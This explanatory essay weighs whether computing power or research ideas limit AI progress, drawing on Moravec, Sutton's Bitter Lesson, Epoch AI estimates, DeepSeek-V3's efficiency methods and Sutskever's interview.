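# Whether compute or ideas are the binding constraint on AI progress

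## What compute, data and ideas contribute to AI progress

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks, large mathematical models that learn from examples. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until the network predicts its examples well. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become more capable as developers have used more computing power, more and better data, and better methods. People disagree about how much each of these matters. Some think that computing power determines progress and that research ideas are plentiful and more or less interchangeable. Others point out that better methods have greatly reduced the computing power needed, and some think that computing power and ideas are each worth little without the other.

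### The three inputs

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey that governments initiated after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, names compute, algorithmic advances and data as the inputs behind progress in frontier AI. Compute is the computing work that goes into AI. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in chips. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Data is the text, images and other material a model learns from, including synthetic data, which computers generate to resemble real data.

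Ideas are proposals for doing more with compute and data, such as a new network design, a different training recipe, a way of filtering web pages or a way of prompting the finished model. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was one such idea. It replaced an older design called the LSTM (long short-term memory network).

Compute, data and ideas overlap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) approximates the training compute for a language model as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer who gets ten times the chips has to use them for a bigger model, more text or some mix, which is why compute and data tend to grow together. Ideas and data also overlap, since a good filter for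 web pages is an idea that improves the data. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, therefore groups the two as "software progress", meaning the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability, whether from better algorithms or better data.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). It has doubled every 5.2 months and risen roughly 10,000-fold in total. The growth comes from more chips working in parallel, longer runs and better chips, and the cost of training has also risen 3.5-fold a year. Datasets have grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year according to Bengio and colleagues. Nobody has a comparable count of ideas, so researchers measure them by their effects.

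### What developers use compute for

Training compute, in the narrow sense, is the computation used in the final run that produces a finished model. That run begins with pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of chips process an enormous dataset for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses.

Staff use experimental compute to test ideas at several scales, generate synthetic data and train models that never reach the public. They cannot replace these experiments with reasoning alone, because small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that checking an innovation at scale may often take much more compute than the research that first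 introduced it.

Inference compute runs the finished model. Reasoning systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, use more of it and do better on hard problems as a result. Laboratories run models for customers, but also use them internally to write code and help with research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months (cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

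Final training runs take up a small part of the AI research budgets that are known. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. These figures are partly projections, because they come from documents shown to investors before the year ended. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs of released models made up 9.6 per cent of the $5 billion. They put the share at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Final runs probably make up a somewhat larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

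Anthropic, the maker of Claude, spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which at most 27 per cent went on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In debates about whether compute limits AI progress, it therefore matters whether people mean compute for R&D or compute for serving customers.

### Measuring ideas in units of compute

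To weigh an idea against a quantity of chips one needs a common unit, and the usual choice is training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an innovation. The calculation has four steps:

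1. Train a model with compute C by the old method and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the same C, add the innovation, and measure again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

An innovation that halves the compute needed for a given result has a gain of 2.

Researchers seldom have the models needed for an exact comparison, so they settle for a lower bound. Toolformer, for instance, is a fairly small language model with extra training in using a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the gain on those tests was above 20. On question answering, the larger model that Toolformer beat had used only about seven times as much compute. The gain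 from a technique can thus depend on the test, and a gain of 20 on arithmetic does not make a model as good overall as 20 times the training compute would, because extra training tends to help with nearly everything.

Toolformer is also an example of elicitation, which means getting more capability out of a trained model through prompting, tools or light further training.

The gain can also vary with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) therefore write it as a function, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C). An innovation is scale-dependent if f(C) changes with C, usually by growing. When they compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the gain was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Such an innovation can look modest in a small experiment and produce a very large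 gain with more compute. It is then hard to divide the credit between the idea and the compute, since the larger gain needed both.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain from software. Suppose physical training compute grows 5 times in a year, and better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for any given capability to a third over the same year. Effective compute has then grown 5 × 3 = 15 times. A developer who used 10²⁵ FLOP last year uses 5 × 10²⁵ this year, and gets a model that would have needed 15 × 10²⁵ with last year's methods. After a second year at the same rates, effective compute is 225 times its original level.

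These rates are illustrative and disputed. The 5 follows the measured trend, though developers have published little about their training compute since 2024. The 3 is one of several central estimates of software progress, which differ widely. Multiplying the two also assumes that the efficiency gain is the same at every scale, which is false for scale-dependent innovations. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is a separate problem because it greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability but does not let developers surpass the larger model with the same budget.

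### Past contribution and present constraint

The binding constraint is the input that would speed progress most if it increased while the others stayed fixed. Economists would call it the input with the highest marginal return, and they often express such returns as an elasticity, the percentage change in output when one input alone rises by one per cent.

Which input limits AI progress now is a different question from which has contributed most so far, though the two are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* describes the story of AI progress as "dominated by scale". That may well be right about the past, but it does not settle which input a laboratory should want more of now.

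The 15-fold example shows that the two questions can have different answers. Physical compute accounts for about 59 per cent of the year's growth and efficiency for about 41 per cent, measured on a logarithmic scale because the two factors multiply. Although compute contributed more, the marginal returns are equal, because a one per cent increase in either factor raises their product, effective compute, by one per cent.

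The product leaves out how hard it is to get that extra one per cent. Cunningham and colleagues separate two steps. In the first, researchers, AI assistants and experiments produce better methods. In the second, those methods, together with training compute and data, produce capability. Someone can therefore believe that ideas are abundant but working methods are scarce, because turning ideas into working methods takes experimental compute. A laboratory with a thousand promising proposals and the chips to test a hundred would gain little from more proposals, while a laboratory with the same chips and only fifty proposals would gain little from more chips.

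Few real cases are that extreme, since a clever researcher can sometimes make do with a smaller experiment. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is near zero, the scarcer input limits output.

A company that spends well will adjust its budget until the last dollar spent on salaries buys as much progress as the last dollar spent on chips. No input is then the best buy at the margin, and the elasticity of the company's research effort with respect to each input equals that input's share of spending, as Cunningham and colleagues derive. An input is a sharper constraint when money cannot buy more of it soon enough. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and describes itself in its filing as "compute-constrained", but it was referring to customer demand it could not meet. A shortage of chips for customers does not by itself prove that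 chips limit research.

### Whether ideas are scarce and whether one idea matters

People who say that ideas are easy to come by often conflate two claims. The first is that ideas as a whole are not the bottleneck, so having more of them would hardly speed progress. The second is that a particular idea is interchangeable with others, so the field would have done about as well without it.

Whether ideas limit AI progress is a separate question from whether any particular idea is replaceable. Ideas could be the limit even if each one is replaceable, because a dozen groups are working towards the same next step and one of them will find it. Alternatively, laboratories might have far more ideas than they can test, so that ideas are not the limit, but one of those ideas might offer an unusually large gain that nobody else was close to finding.

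An idea's replaceability is how soon and how completely others would have supplied it if its author had not published it. If an idea has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 and someone else would have published it six months later, its author has given the field six months of doubled efficiency rather than a permanent doubling. If the substitute would have had a gain of only 1.5, some of the benefit lasts beyond six months, until a better substitute appears. Some evidence on replaceability comes from multiple discovery, where two or more people or groups find the same idea independently. Such cases provide little evidence about whether ideas in general are scarce.

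### Why the answer matters

A researcher who has found a better method, and who worries about the pace of AI, has to decide whether to publish it. Withholding it achieves little if others would have it within weeks. The method may also leak through rumours, training on a leading model's outputs, studying the model's behaviour, or simply knowing that something is possible, all of which Denain and Wu mention. But a competitor who knows the method must still train a new model with it, and Epoch AI takes three months as a plausible length for that run. Elicitation methods spread more easily than most. Davidson and colleagues found that the extra training they require typically costs less than 1 per cent of the original run, so many people who could never train a frontier model could afford to use them.

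Forecasters need an answer because the growth of compute may not last. The largest training runs already cost around $500 million in compute, according to Bengio and colleagues, and projections for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion. If physical compute stopped growing and software kept improving at its current rate, effective compute in the example above would grow by a factor of 3 a year instead of 15. Growth would be slower still if software progress itself depends on ever larger runs and experiments.

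The same uncertainty affects the debate about whether AI could speed up its own development. AI systems that do research add to the supply of ideas and labour, but not directly to the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this could lead to self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. In their model, acceleration is self-sustaining only if each extra point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, and they think the figure has been rising. They stress that the calibration is very uncertain, partly because it lacks a good estimate of how far research labour, human or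 artificial, can replace experimental compute. The one attempt they cite to measure this was inconclusive.

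## The case that compute sets the pace and ideas are cheap

The belief that computing power sets the pace of AI is at least fifty years old. In the 1970s Hans Moravec worked on computer vision at Stanford, using a computer called the PDP-10. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he estimated that the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as edge detection, to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply just one of these operations, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Because a program doesn't need to apply every operation to every part of an image, he lowered his estimate of the shortfall to a factor of about 100,000.

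Moravec blamed the gap for the field's disappointing progress. He thought researchers already knew brute-force methods that would work on a fast enough machine, but were looking instead for efficient shortcuts that might not exist. He compared them to people trying to design the perfect aeroplane from first principles. With enough engine power, he argued, "a shingle will fly", and engineers learn aerodynamics faster once they have bad aeroplanes to experiment with.

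His adviser, John McCarthy, disagreed. McCarthy used to joke that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins rather than better computers, as Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy wrote that existing ideas might not be enough even with a billion times the processing power. He also pointed out that anyone who knew a brute-force solution to vision could already show it working, only slowly. By Moravec's own figures, a full analysis of one picture would take 160,000 seconds (about 44 hours) on the PDP-10 and about nine hours on a newer machine.

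That is a good objection to the claim that researchers already knew the methods, but a weaker one to the claim that compute was holding them back, because someone who waits nine hours for each picture cannot try many methods. McCarthy himself acknowledged that the shortest path to AI might include the million-fold increase in computing power.

Two decades later, Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI improves as fast as its researchers' hardware does. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI programs still ran at about one million instructions per second, because money was short and research groups bought cheaper machines rather than faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching about 500 million instructions per second by 1998. Programs then began to read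 text, recognise speech and drive cars across country.

Chess was the exception. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the lean years, and chess programs improved steadily until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. This is the nearest Moravec's account comes to a controlled comparison, but he notes that the prestige of chess also attracted talented programmers and machine designers, so chess had more people thinking about it as well as more hardware. He credits its progress partly to "a handful of good ideas", which programmers selected by trial and error, and especially to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

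Predicting abilities from hardware also requires knowing how much hardware each ability takes. Moravec's estimate for the whole brain rose a hundredfold, from 10¹² operations per second in the early 1970s to 10¹⁴ in the late 1990s. His argument is most convincing for the senses, where the amount of raw data alone would overwhelm a slow machine. In *Ripples and Puddles* he granted that McCarthy's side could seem plausible about reasoning.

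### What Sutton claims in "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew the broader conclusion from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation work best in the end, "and by a large margin". He attributes this to the falling price of computing. A project seldom lasts long enough for the available compute to grow much, so researchers treat it as fixed and try to improve their systems by building in what people know about the problem. This works for a while, but the added knowledge complicates the system and makes it harder to use more compute when more arrives. Progress then levels off, and a simpler method based on search or learning overtakes the system.

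Sutton gives four examples:

- **Chess.** Most researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and were dismayed when Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of moves.
- **Go.** The same thing happened twenty years later. The winning programs combined search with self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself.
- **Speech recognition.** In a 1970s competition, some entrants hand-coded knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical programs that did much more computation. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, later went further in the same direction.
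- **Computer vision.** Early researchers wrote programs to look for edges or cylinders. Modern neural networks learn what to look for, and do much better.

The winning systems did contain some human knowledge. According to Moravec, Deep Blue's builders gave it a large database of openings and endings and tuned its scoring of positions with the help of grandmasters. The vision networks that Sutton describes still use convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image and so builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. The examples support relying less on hand-coded knowledge, but they do not show that a system can do without any.

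Sutton's claim is narrower than some people who cite it suggest. He says that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but that in practice they compete for researchers' time. He also doesn't say that compute is enough. In his account of speech recognition, hand-coding turned out to be a waste once massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use".

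He singles out search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving however much compute they are given, which implies that some ideas are far more valuable than others. He advises researchers to look for methods of that kind.

Samuel Albanie, a researcher at Google DeepMind, holds a stronger version of this view, which he calls the "Compute Theory of Everything". In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) describes spending months at Oxford on carefully designed vision networks, until a simple system with far more training compute beat them in early 2021. He concludes that sophisticated ideas often don't build on one another the way compute does. His experience fits Sutton's pattern well, but it is weaker evidence about ideas in general, because the simple system also came from someone's idea.

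### The sifting argument

Moravec and Sutton are mostly concerned with the compute that runs a method. Another argument for the importance of compute concerns the experiments that show which methods work:

1. Researchers can think of many more plausible improvements than they can test.
2. Most of those improvements fail, or stop helping, in large models.
3. Neither reasoning nor small tests can reliably identify the exceptions.
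4. The rate at which researchers find working methods therefore depends on how many large experiments they can afford.

Moravec made a version of this argument in 1976, when he wrote that more processing power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment instead of arguing about them. The modern version relies heavily on accounts from people who have worked inside laboratories. Paino's remark about methods that look good only at small scale supports the second and third steps. The first step rests on a common impression that researchers can easily use whatever compute they get. That impression is plausible, but nobody has counted the untested ideas.

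How convincing people find this argument may depend on what they think research is like. Suppose Alice struggles to think of anything that would work, but when a proposal looks right to her, it usually is. Bob sees promising proposals everywhere, and nearly all of them fail. Alice will tend to think that ideas limit progress, and Bob that compute does.

Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Let each test cost 10²² FLOP. Alice has four proposals a year and half of them work, so she finds two working methods and uses 4 × 10²² FLOP. More compute would not help her. Bob, like the laboratory in the earlier example, has a thousand proposals and the compute to test a hundred. Only 1 per cent of his proposals work, so he finds about one working method a year, and twice the compute would give him two. As long as proposals do not run out,

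working methods found per year = p × E / c

where p is the share of proposals that work, E is the compute available for experiments and c is the compute that each test takes.

In practice, laboratories try proposals on small models first and promote the ones that do well to larger runs. This lowers the average compute used per test, but some weak proposals get through and fail only in a larger run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* includes an informal transcript of a conversation about GPT-4.5 in which an OpenAI team member mentions "a number of very large de-risking runs". This fits what is known of research budgets, in which final training runs take a small share.

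A new method can also reduce the compute needed for training while increasing the compute needed for experiments. Epoch AI gives an example in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Thanks to better post-training techniques, a model that cost only $20 million to pre-train could match one that cost about $200 million, and post-training cost about $2 million for each. The total cost of development did not necessarily fall, because the experiments needed more compute. People who accept the sifting argument would expect this, and would not count the tenfold saving in pre-training as evidence that compute matters less.

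Two points complicate this case. First, a shortage of experimental compute is partly a matter of choice. Checking a small change to a very large model takes a lot of compute and little of a researcher's time, while exploring an unfamiliar design on small models takes little compute and a lot of time. Researchers at a laboratory that prefers the first kind of work will feel short of chips even if they are also short of new designs. Second, data can also be a constraint. In Lockwood's transcript, a member of the GPT-4.5 team says that OpenAI's research was largely "compute-constrained" up to GPT-4, but that with GPT-4.5 some of it became "much more data bound", a constraint that more chips alone would not have removed.

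### Ideas that had to wait

Good ideas can also fail in small experiments. Moravec noticed something similar in the 1990s, when old approaches began to work on faster machines: "Seeds long ago alleged barren are suddenly sprouting."

Epoch AI suggests two recent cases: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, and the training behind reasoning systems. Both would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, released in 2019, but probably matter a great deal at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. People could have had these ideas earlier, and to some extent did, but needed large models to test them. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its intermediate steps, may be another case.

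If this is typical, when someone first proposes a method matters less than when models become large enough for it. Publishing RLHF five years earlier might have changed little, because by the time it was useful, several groups would have had models big enough to try it on.

Moravec tells a similar story about computer chips. In the mid-1970s, engineers warned that chips could not shrink much further. Research laboratories had already had the solutions for years, and companies turned them into products once the need became acute. The story supports the view that good ideas often go unused until someone has the money and motive to use them. It also shows that growth in compute depends on ideas, in this case about light, materials and circuit design.

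The waiting argument has a selection problem, though, because people remember the old ideas that worked once compute arrived and forget the ones that never did. The successes can't show how often more compute makes a failed idea work, or how often a field has plenty of compute but lacks the right method, which was McCarthy's worry. They do show that a failed experiment on a small model is weak evidence against a method that might need a large one.

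### From cheap ideas to interchangeable ones

People often use the sifting and waiting arguments to argue further that it hardly matters who has a particular idea. They reason that plausible ideas are common and nobody can tell in advance which are good, so a researcher whose idea succeeds knew little that others did not. Compute determines when anyone can test the idea, and once there is enough of it, several groups can run similar experiments. On this view, if one researcher had not done the work, another would soon have found the same method or something equally good.

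The weakest step is the last one, because the premises are about untested proposals and the conclusion is about methods that have passed the test. Proposals are interchangeable before testing, but one that is known to work can't be swapped for any other. In Bob's case it takes a hundred tests on average, or 10²⁴ FLOP, to find one method that works. A researcher who publishes a working method, with convincing results at scale, spares each reader much of that compute. So if the sifting argument is right, untested ideas are easy to come by, but finding one that works takes a lot of compute.

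For ideas to be interchangeable, two more things must be true. First, the methods that survive testing must have similar value or close substitutes. The evidence that Epoch AI reviews gives little support for this. In one set of experiments, two innovations produced most of the measured efficiency gain, though the researchers had to extrapolate a long way from small models. Second, other groups must be running the same or equivalent tests at around the same time. This depends on how often people rediscover each other's ideas, which we cannot determine from facts about compute. Expensive experiments may even make rediscovery less likely, because fewer groups can afford to run them.

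People who think that ideas matter more have a simpler reply to Sutton, which is that general methods are ideas. They usually cite the transformer. But in a podcast interview with Filan, *45 - Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Albanie describes transformers as a natural continuation of convolutional networks, with fewer built-in assumptions and a more general use of computation. On this account, others could also see this next step, and somebody would have developed the transformer.

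Sutton's advice to use general methods that learn from data may point in the right direction, but it doesn't specify a design. The older LSTM was also such a method, and a researcher following the advice would have chosen it over hand-coded grammar. Yet in the comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as compute increased. The researcher could not have known from the advice alone which of the two would make better use of more chips.

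Another reply is that, because most ideas fail, good judgement about which ones to test is especially valuable. If only 1 per cent of Bob's proposals work, a colleague who can pick out a set of which 2 per cent work would help him as much as doubling his experimental compute. Perfect judgement could in principle raise Bob's success rate a hundredfold, but it could only double Alice's, because half of her proposals already work.

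This works only if such judgement exists, because if the failures are truly unpredictable, nobody can raise the 1 per cent and Bob is right to ask for more chips. The failures do seem at least partly predictable. In Lockwood's transcript, a speaker from OpenAI says that researchers can predict a larger model's test loss, a measure of its errors on text outside its training data. Better predictions like this let a laboratory reject a bad method after a small run, which reduces c in the formula above and has the same effect as buying more compute for experiments.

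## The case that ideas set the pace

People who think ideas set the pace argue that developers could get far more out of the compute they already have, and that progress depends on how soon somebody finds a way to do it. They seldom deny that bigger models work better.

### Comparing the growth of methods and compute

*Algorithmic improvement is probably faster than scaling now* (Wentworth, 2023) compares how fast methods improve with how fast compute grows. It starts from a 2020 OpenAI test that measured how much compute the best image-recognition networks of each period between 2012 and 2020 needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. That amount fell by a factor of 44 over about seven years, halving roughly every 16 months. Compute seemed to be growing much faster at the time. OpenAI had separately estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4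 months between 2012 and 2018.

That trend soon ended. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2017, and the forecast that Wentworth used put GPT-4, six years later, at only 10 to 20 times as much. Newer studies estimated that compute for the largest models doubled about every 10 months and the efficiency of vision methods about every 9, but the margins of error were too large to tell the two rates apart. Wentworth favored ideas because of language models, although he had no careful measurements of them. He guessed that the Chinchilla result alone was worth at least a factor of 4, and he counted recent progress in prompting and fine-tuning on top of that.

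The Chinchilla paper found that developers had been building their models too large and training them on too little text for the compute they used. Laboratories had enough chips but used them badly because they didn't know the right ratio of model size to text. Some people object that the finding is hardly an idea, since anyone with enough chips could have tried using more text. But Wentworth counts any better use of the same compute as algorithmic progress, which seems reasonable here.

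Two of his numbers now look doubtful. He used a compute doubling time of 10 months, but Epoch AI's figure for frontier language models is 5.2 months. One reader also recalculated the gain from Chinchilla and got 1.6 to 2 instead of 4. With these figures, compute seems to be growing faster than software is improving, though estimates of software progress vary too much to rule out his conclusion.

A bigger problem is that researchers found the improvements behind the factor of 44 while their computers were also getting faster. Nobody knows how many they would have found with 2012 computers. The factor is useful for predicting how much compute a capability will need, but much less useful for judging what was holding researchers back.

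### Compute that researchers didn't bother to save

Another argument assumes that people economise on whatever is scarce. In October 2017 Stanford started DAWNBench, a contest to train networks as quickly and cheaply as possible. The first entry for the ImageNet image-recognition task took 10 days and cost $1,112. Within a year the best entries took 18 minutes for $35, or 30 minutes for $14. Much of the speedup came from more and newer chips, but the time on a single Google processor also fell, from 12.5 hours to 2 hours 44 minutes.

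The winning team relied mainly on known techniques, such as training on small images first and enlarging them later. If compute had been scarce, we would expect everyone to have been using these techniques already. Most researchers also searched for good training settings by trying every combination on a grid, although more efficient methods existed.

This is decent evidence that ordinary projects in 2018 had compute to spare. It is odd evidence for a shortage of ideas, though, because the field already had the ideas and wasn't using them. It lacked engineers with the time to build them into everyone's software, or a good enough reason to spend that time when renting another chip was cheaper. ImageNet was also a small problem by then, needing about a ten-thousandth of the compute that went into AlphaGo. A team working at the frontier with too few chips has much more reason to use them efficiently.

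### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek was such a team. Export controls limited its access to the best chips, so it trained on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made to comply with the rules. H800s in the same machine exchange data at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for H100s, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's staff.

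The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) reports that the company trained V3 in 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 of these chips, and that the model was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 30.84 million hours on H100s, or 11 times as many.

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. This covers only the final run and excludes earlier research and trial runs, which usually take up most of a laboratory's research compute. It also excludes the cost of training one of DeepSeek's R1 models, which the company used to improve V3's reasoning by distillation.

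People usually credit three methods for the low cost, but they save different things.

**Mixture of experts** saves computation. An ordinary, "dense" network uses every parameter to process every token. DeepSeek divided much of V3 into small sub-networks called experts. In each layer that has them, a router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, and one shared expert handles every token. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 405B.

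The experts sit on different chips, so the chips have to exchange data. DeepSeek's engineers found that this communication would have taken about as long as the computation, so they ran the two at the same time and restricted each token to experts on at most four machines. Both measures helped make up for the H800's slower links.

**Low-precision training** saves memory and time by using fewer bits for each number in a network. Developers commonly use 16. DeepSeek did most of the large multiplications in an 8-bit format called FP8, which halves the memory needed for those numbers and in theory doubles the speed. But one unusually large value can force all its neighbours onto too coarse a scale, causing rounding errors. To limit these, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups and kept the most sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. In tests, the model's training error stayed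 within 0.25 per cent of that of a 16-bit version.

**Multi-head latent attention** saves memory when a trained model runs. To produce each new token, a transformer uses two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. It caches them to avoid recomputing them, and the cache gets very large for long texts. Earlier methods shrank the cache by having several parts of the attention mechanism share keys and values, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that they performed worse than attention without sharing. DeepSeek instead trained the network to compress the keys and values into a short vector, which is cached in their place. V3's cache takes up 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 405B, so a text of 100,000 tokens takes about 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

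The attention method therefore explains little of the difference in training hours. (It may matter more for reasoning models, which generate huge numbers of practice answers during training.) Most of the difference probably comes from mixture of experts. V3 needs 9.8 times fewer operations per token than Llama 405B, and both trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so this alone nearly accounts for the factor of 11. Communication seems to have cancelled out much of the speedup from FP8.

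GPU-hours on different chips are not directly comparable, but adjusting for this would make DeepSeek look more efficient, because an hour on an H800 is worth somewhat less than an hour on an H100. The choice of Llama 405B as the comparison matters more, because it is a very large dense model and so needs a lot of compute. Qwen-72B, a smaller dense model, takes 394 billion operations per token, only 1.6 times as many as V3. DeepSeek reports better results for V3 than for Qwen, so the saving for equal performance is probably larger than that, but a comparison with Qwen would have shown a smaller saving than the one with Llama.

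Josephson instead argues that DeepSeek's most useful methods work best at large scale, so the company could benefit from them only because it had a lot of compute by most people's standards. This is plausible, since a small model with short inputs has little need of a compressed cache, for example. But the experiments he and his colleagues ran provide little support for it. The team used a model with 165 million parameters and did not test a full mixture of experts. They did test multi-query attention, one of the earlier remedies for the large cache, and found no gain in training, as one would expect of a method for saving memory at inference.

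Researchers can use small experiments to discover methods that help at large scale. They first demonstrated the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention with about 10¹⁹ FLOP each, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train V3.

Confirming that a method will work in a frontier model takes far more computation. After trials on small models, DeepSeek tested FP8 on a model about the size of V3's predecessor, using about a trillion tokens. At 155 billion operations per token, that is about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The comparison also needs a second run in 16 bits, so checking this one method would have taken about 8 per cent as much computation as training V3.

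### Sutskever's "age of research"

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, released on 25 November 2025, Ilya Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now, he said, it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His view is hard to dismiss because he knows scaling well. He co-authored the AlexNet and GPT-3 papers, co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. He now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has raised $3 billion and has no product.

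In his account, pre-training gave companies a recipe that reliably turned compute and data into better models. The recipe was a much safer investment than telling researchers to discover something, so everyone used it, and there are now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". But the supply of text is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

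Sutskever treats ideas and the means to carry them out as separate bottlenecks, and thinks their relative importance has changed over time. In the 1990s people had good ideas, but their computers could only run demonstrations too small to convince anyone. He thinks compute has since grown so much that testing an idea seldom requires the largest cluster. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he reckons is equivalent to about two of today's GPUs. But he says more compute helps a great deal in building the best possible system, especially when all the competitors use the same approach.

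Patel, who hosts the podcast, pointed out that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. He asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer. He cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that the large companies divide their compute among many products and lines of work, and that SSI has enough compute to show whether its approach is right.

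Later in the interview, Sutskever said he chooses ideas by relying on a conviction about how AI ought to work, drawn partly from the brain. He holds on to it when experiments go against him, because the experiment may contain a bug. This kind of judgement would make Bob's thousand proposals manageable, but it could equally keep a researcher attached to a bad idea for years. Outsiders can't tell which is happening at SSI, because Sutskever would not describe his ideas. He also has a commercial interest in saying that a company with fewer chips can win.

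He qualified the headline claim three days later. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. Further gains from scaling therefore neither refute nor support his claim, which will be difficult to test until someone can say what is missing.

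### The argument from the brain

People learn from much less data than models do, which Sutskever takes as his best clue to what is missing. A fifteen-year-old has seen far less data than a model and knows far fewer facts, but in his view understands them more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. A teenager can learn to drive with about ten hours of practice.

By a rough estimate, a person takes in a billion tokens of language while growing up. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion, nearly 15,000 times as many. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years, while V3's chips, at 700 watts each, would have used around 2,000 megawatt-hours in training. Since people learn from so little data and energy, some method of doing so must exist.

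The gap in data is better evidence for this than the gap in energy, which may come as much from the difference between brain cells and silicon chips as from how brains learn. Even the gap in data is uncertain, because a word count leaves out everything else a child sees, hears and touches.

The most common objection is that evolution did part of the training. A newborn's brain was shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection, so the fair comparison might be between a model's whole training and evolution plus childhood. Sutskever accepts much of this for vision, hearing and movement. He says that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his life at home. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them quickly and reliably. He concludes that people probably have a better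 general way of learning than models do.

It's a good reply, but I don't think it's decisive evidence even on his own terms, because people may learn to program by reusing much older abilities, such as planning and following rules.

Evolution may also have supplied the general learning method itself. In that case a better method exists, but finding it took an enormous amount of trial and error, and people could need a lot of compute to find it again.

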